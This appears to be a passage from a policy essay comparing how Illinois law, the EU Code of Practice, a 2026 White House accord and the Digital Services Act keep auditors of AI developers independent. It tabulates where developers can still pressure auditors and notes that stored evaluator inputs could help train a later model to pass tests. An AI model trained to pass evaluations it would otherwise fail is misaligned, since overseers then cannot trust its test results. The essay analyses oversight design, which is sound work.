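An Illinois developer faces a penalty if it has no independent audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its compliance or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum first penalty is $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The same company would risk a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act, and up to $600 million under the Digital Services Act if that law applied to it.

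The small penalty does little to deter a developer from obstructing an audit, which is not on the Act's list of violations anyway. But it also gives the developer less reason to fight a critical finding. Breaking the framework is itself a violation, so an auditor who reports a departure from it gives the attorney general evidence against its own client. If penalties were in the hundreds of millions, the client would press the auditor much harder over the wording of the finding.

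The Act does not penalize an auditor for a careless or dishonest report. It also gives an audit firm no protected way to warn the state if the developer rejects its findings. The whistleblower section protects employees responsible for managing critical incidents, while the audit section lets the developer impose confidentiality on the firm.

### The European code

Under the EU Code, a developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

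The second exception is realistic because few organisations do this work, but the developer runs the search. If the developer offered two weeks of access and a low fee, good evaluators might decline, and the developer could then report that nobody suitable was available. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, which would at least let rejected or discouraged evaluators tell the regulator about the terms.

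The Code protects the test better than the Illinois law does. A developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a later model to pass. The developer must also include available outside reports in its own report to the EU's AI Office, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could therefore write a contract that keeps an evaluator's report from the regulator.

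Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act still requires a company that does not sign to evaluate its most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the company for failing to do so. But the company can argue that it met this requirement without hiring outsiders.

### The White House accord

The accord describes four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether these controls work as intended. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

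The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's head, Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", and the text leaves room for a later law.

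The White House task force responsible for the accord adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 it met the companies, and they agreed on dates. SpaceX was by then listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
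| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

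The companies are thus due to hire auditors up to a month before settling the standards those auditors will check. An auditor might help write the standards during that month and would then be judging its own work. It would be safer for the company to publish the standards first. As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

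The board committee is the accord's strongest protection for auditors. If an executive disputes a finding, the auditor can take it to directors who do not run the product. But the accord does not give the committee power to hire or dismiss the auditor, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for a first meeting by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

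Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the December commitment through the evaluators they named in the autumn, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". The accord does not define "independent", so it is unclear whether METR's embedded team or Accenture qualifies. A company that broke its promise would mostly risk its reputation, but it could also face a consumer-protection claim if it falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor.

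The accord would probably not excuse a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if that document requires audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord requires no incident reports and sets almost no terms for audits. If Congress enacted the accord without adding such requirements, the law would still not meet the Illinois test, though Congress could override state law altogether.

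### Paid auditors under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 limits auditors' other business with a platform more tightly than any of the AI rules do. An auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. A similar rule for AI would stop a firm that designed a developer's safety controls from auditing them six months later. It would also probably stop Apollo from auditing a developer's monitoring of its coding agents within a year of selling it a tool for the job.

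The ten-year limit on tenure is much weaker. Even a three-year limit did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Ten years also gives an auditor plenty of time to become dependent on one large platform.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the auditing, though X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist. Auditors found several platforms in breach of some of their duties, so auditors do not always give a clean report to the client that chooses and pays them. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so their reports left out some of the most disputed questions.

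These reports contain declarations of independence, but they cannot show how independent the auditors were. Nobody repeated a random sample of the checks, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, and readers cannot compare the drafts with the final versions. An auditor might report six minor breaches to look strict and leave out a serious one. Comparing auditors' conclusions with what the Commission later finds on the same duties would be a better test.

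### Where clients can still apply pressure

For each step of a commissioned evaluation, the table lists the rule that most limits the client and what the client could still do under that rule.

| Step | Strongest rule | What the client can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Illinois and the Digital Services Act require an audit every year. | In Illinois, keep incident reporting outside the audit |
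| Writing the questions | The Digital Services Act has the auditor check duties written into law. | Argue for a narrow reading of a vague duty |
| Picking the evaluator | The Digital Services Act excludes firms with recent related business. | Choose the most lenient of the rest |
| Granting access | The Digital Services Act covers data, premises and questions. | Answer slowly, or bury the auditor in documents |
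| Fieldwork | The Digital Services Act forbids hampering or unduly influencing the audit. | Make suggestions that stop short of undue influence |
| Draft | None sets a deadline for accepting it. | Keep asking for revisions |
| Client comments | The Digital Services Act's ban on undue influence applies here too. | Ask for softer wording, with no public record |
| Publication | Illinois requires publication within 30 days, with reasons for redactions. | Redact too much and give a vague reason |
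| Next contract | The Digital Services Act ends the relationship after ten years. | Replace a critical auditor after one |

Protection is weakest at the start and end of an audit. In the British survey, reports were most closely linked to the client's influence over the questions. Under the Illinois law and the accord, the company largely writes the standards for its own audit. None of the rules stops a company from replacing an auditor because of the auditor's findings.

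American securities law has an inexpensive partial remedy for the second problem. When a listed company dismisses its financial auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, a developer could still drop METR after a harsh report, but it would have to disclose any recent disagreements, and METR could publicly dispute its account.

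### Overseers and accreditation

Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord's main gap is that it sets no rules on who may be an auditor. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that a firm is competent and impartial. Schellman would gain from such rules, but the gap is real, and the Illinois law fills only part of it.

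Accreditation could keep out firms with no relevant skills. It would do less to reduce pressure from clients, because competent firms also want to be hired again. Certifying auditors did not solve this problem in Gujarat, where the reforms that worked included having someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

An overseer of auditors could provide those checks. After the Enron scandal, Congress created one for financial auditors in 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can inspect and punish audit firms. An equivalent for AI auditors could select a few audits each year, read the unredacted evidence and the client's comments, and repeat some of the tests. It could also check whether the auditor had seen the evidence it relied on and whether any finding in the draft was missing from the final report.

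Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could raise that fee to fund inspections. The inspectors would need a right to see the auditor's working papers, which would conflict with the developer's current right to restrict notes and copies.

Cost is a common objection to such schemes. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements to match the risk. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less. For a company just above that line, a $2 million audit would cost about 0.4% of revenue. But a small company could train a dangerous model while still exempt.

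A shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Suppose eight developers fall under the Illinois law and each audit takes 15 specialists four months. The audits would then take 40 person-years of work, which is manageable for a field of a few hundred people. But if all eight ran at once in early 2028, they would need 120 specialists, many of whom already test models for the same developers. Spreading the audits over the year would help.

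Strict independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. If five firms can audit a developer, but the developer has invested in one, had another design its controls and buys software from a third, only two remain. The developer may then have less choice, but the two firms also know they are hard to replace, which could make them more willing to deliver bad news. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, so joint teams could increase the supply of auditors. A new product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI certification company, similarly combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

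An overseer could also fall under the influence of the people it regulates, a problem known as capture. Its experts would mostly come from developers and their evaluators, and many might hope to return. Established firms could write the accreditation rules to suit themselves, for example by demanding years of formal audit experience that a nonprofit such as METR would lack. Cooling-off periods and published inspection reports would reduce these risks, though cooling-off periods would make recruiting harder.

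An auditor who visits once a year sees what the developer has prepared for the visit, and placing evaluators inside companies could solve this problem. A law could give embedded evaluators the right to see internal models and report to the state, and could forbid the developer to remove them without the state's consent. Their access would then no longer depend on the developer's invitation, making the arrangement closer to bank supervision. Evaluators who worked alongside staff for years might come to share the staff's view of what is normal, so they would have to rotate, and their replacements would have to come from the same small pool of specialists.
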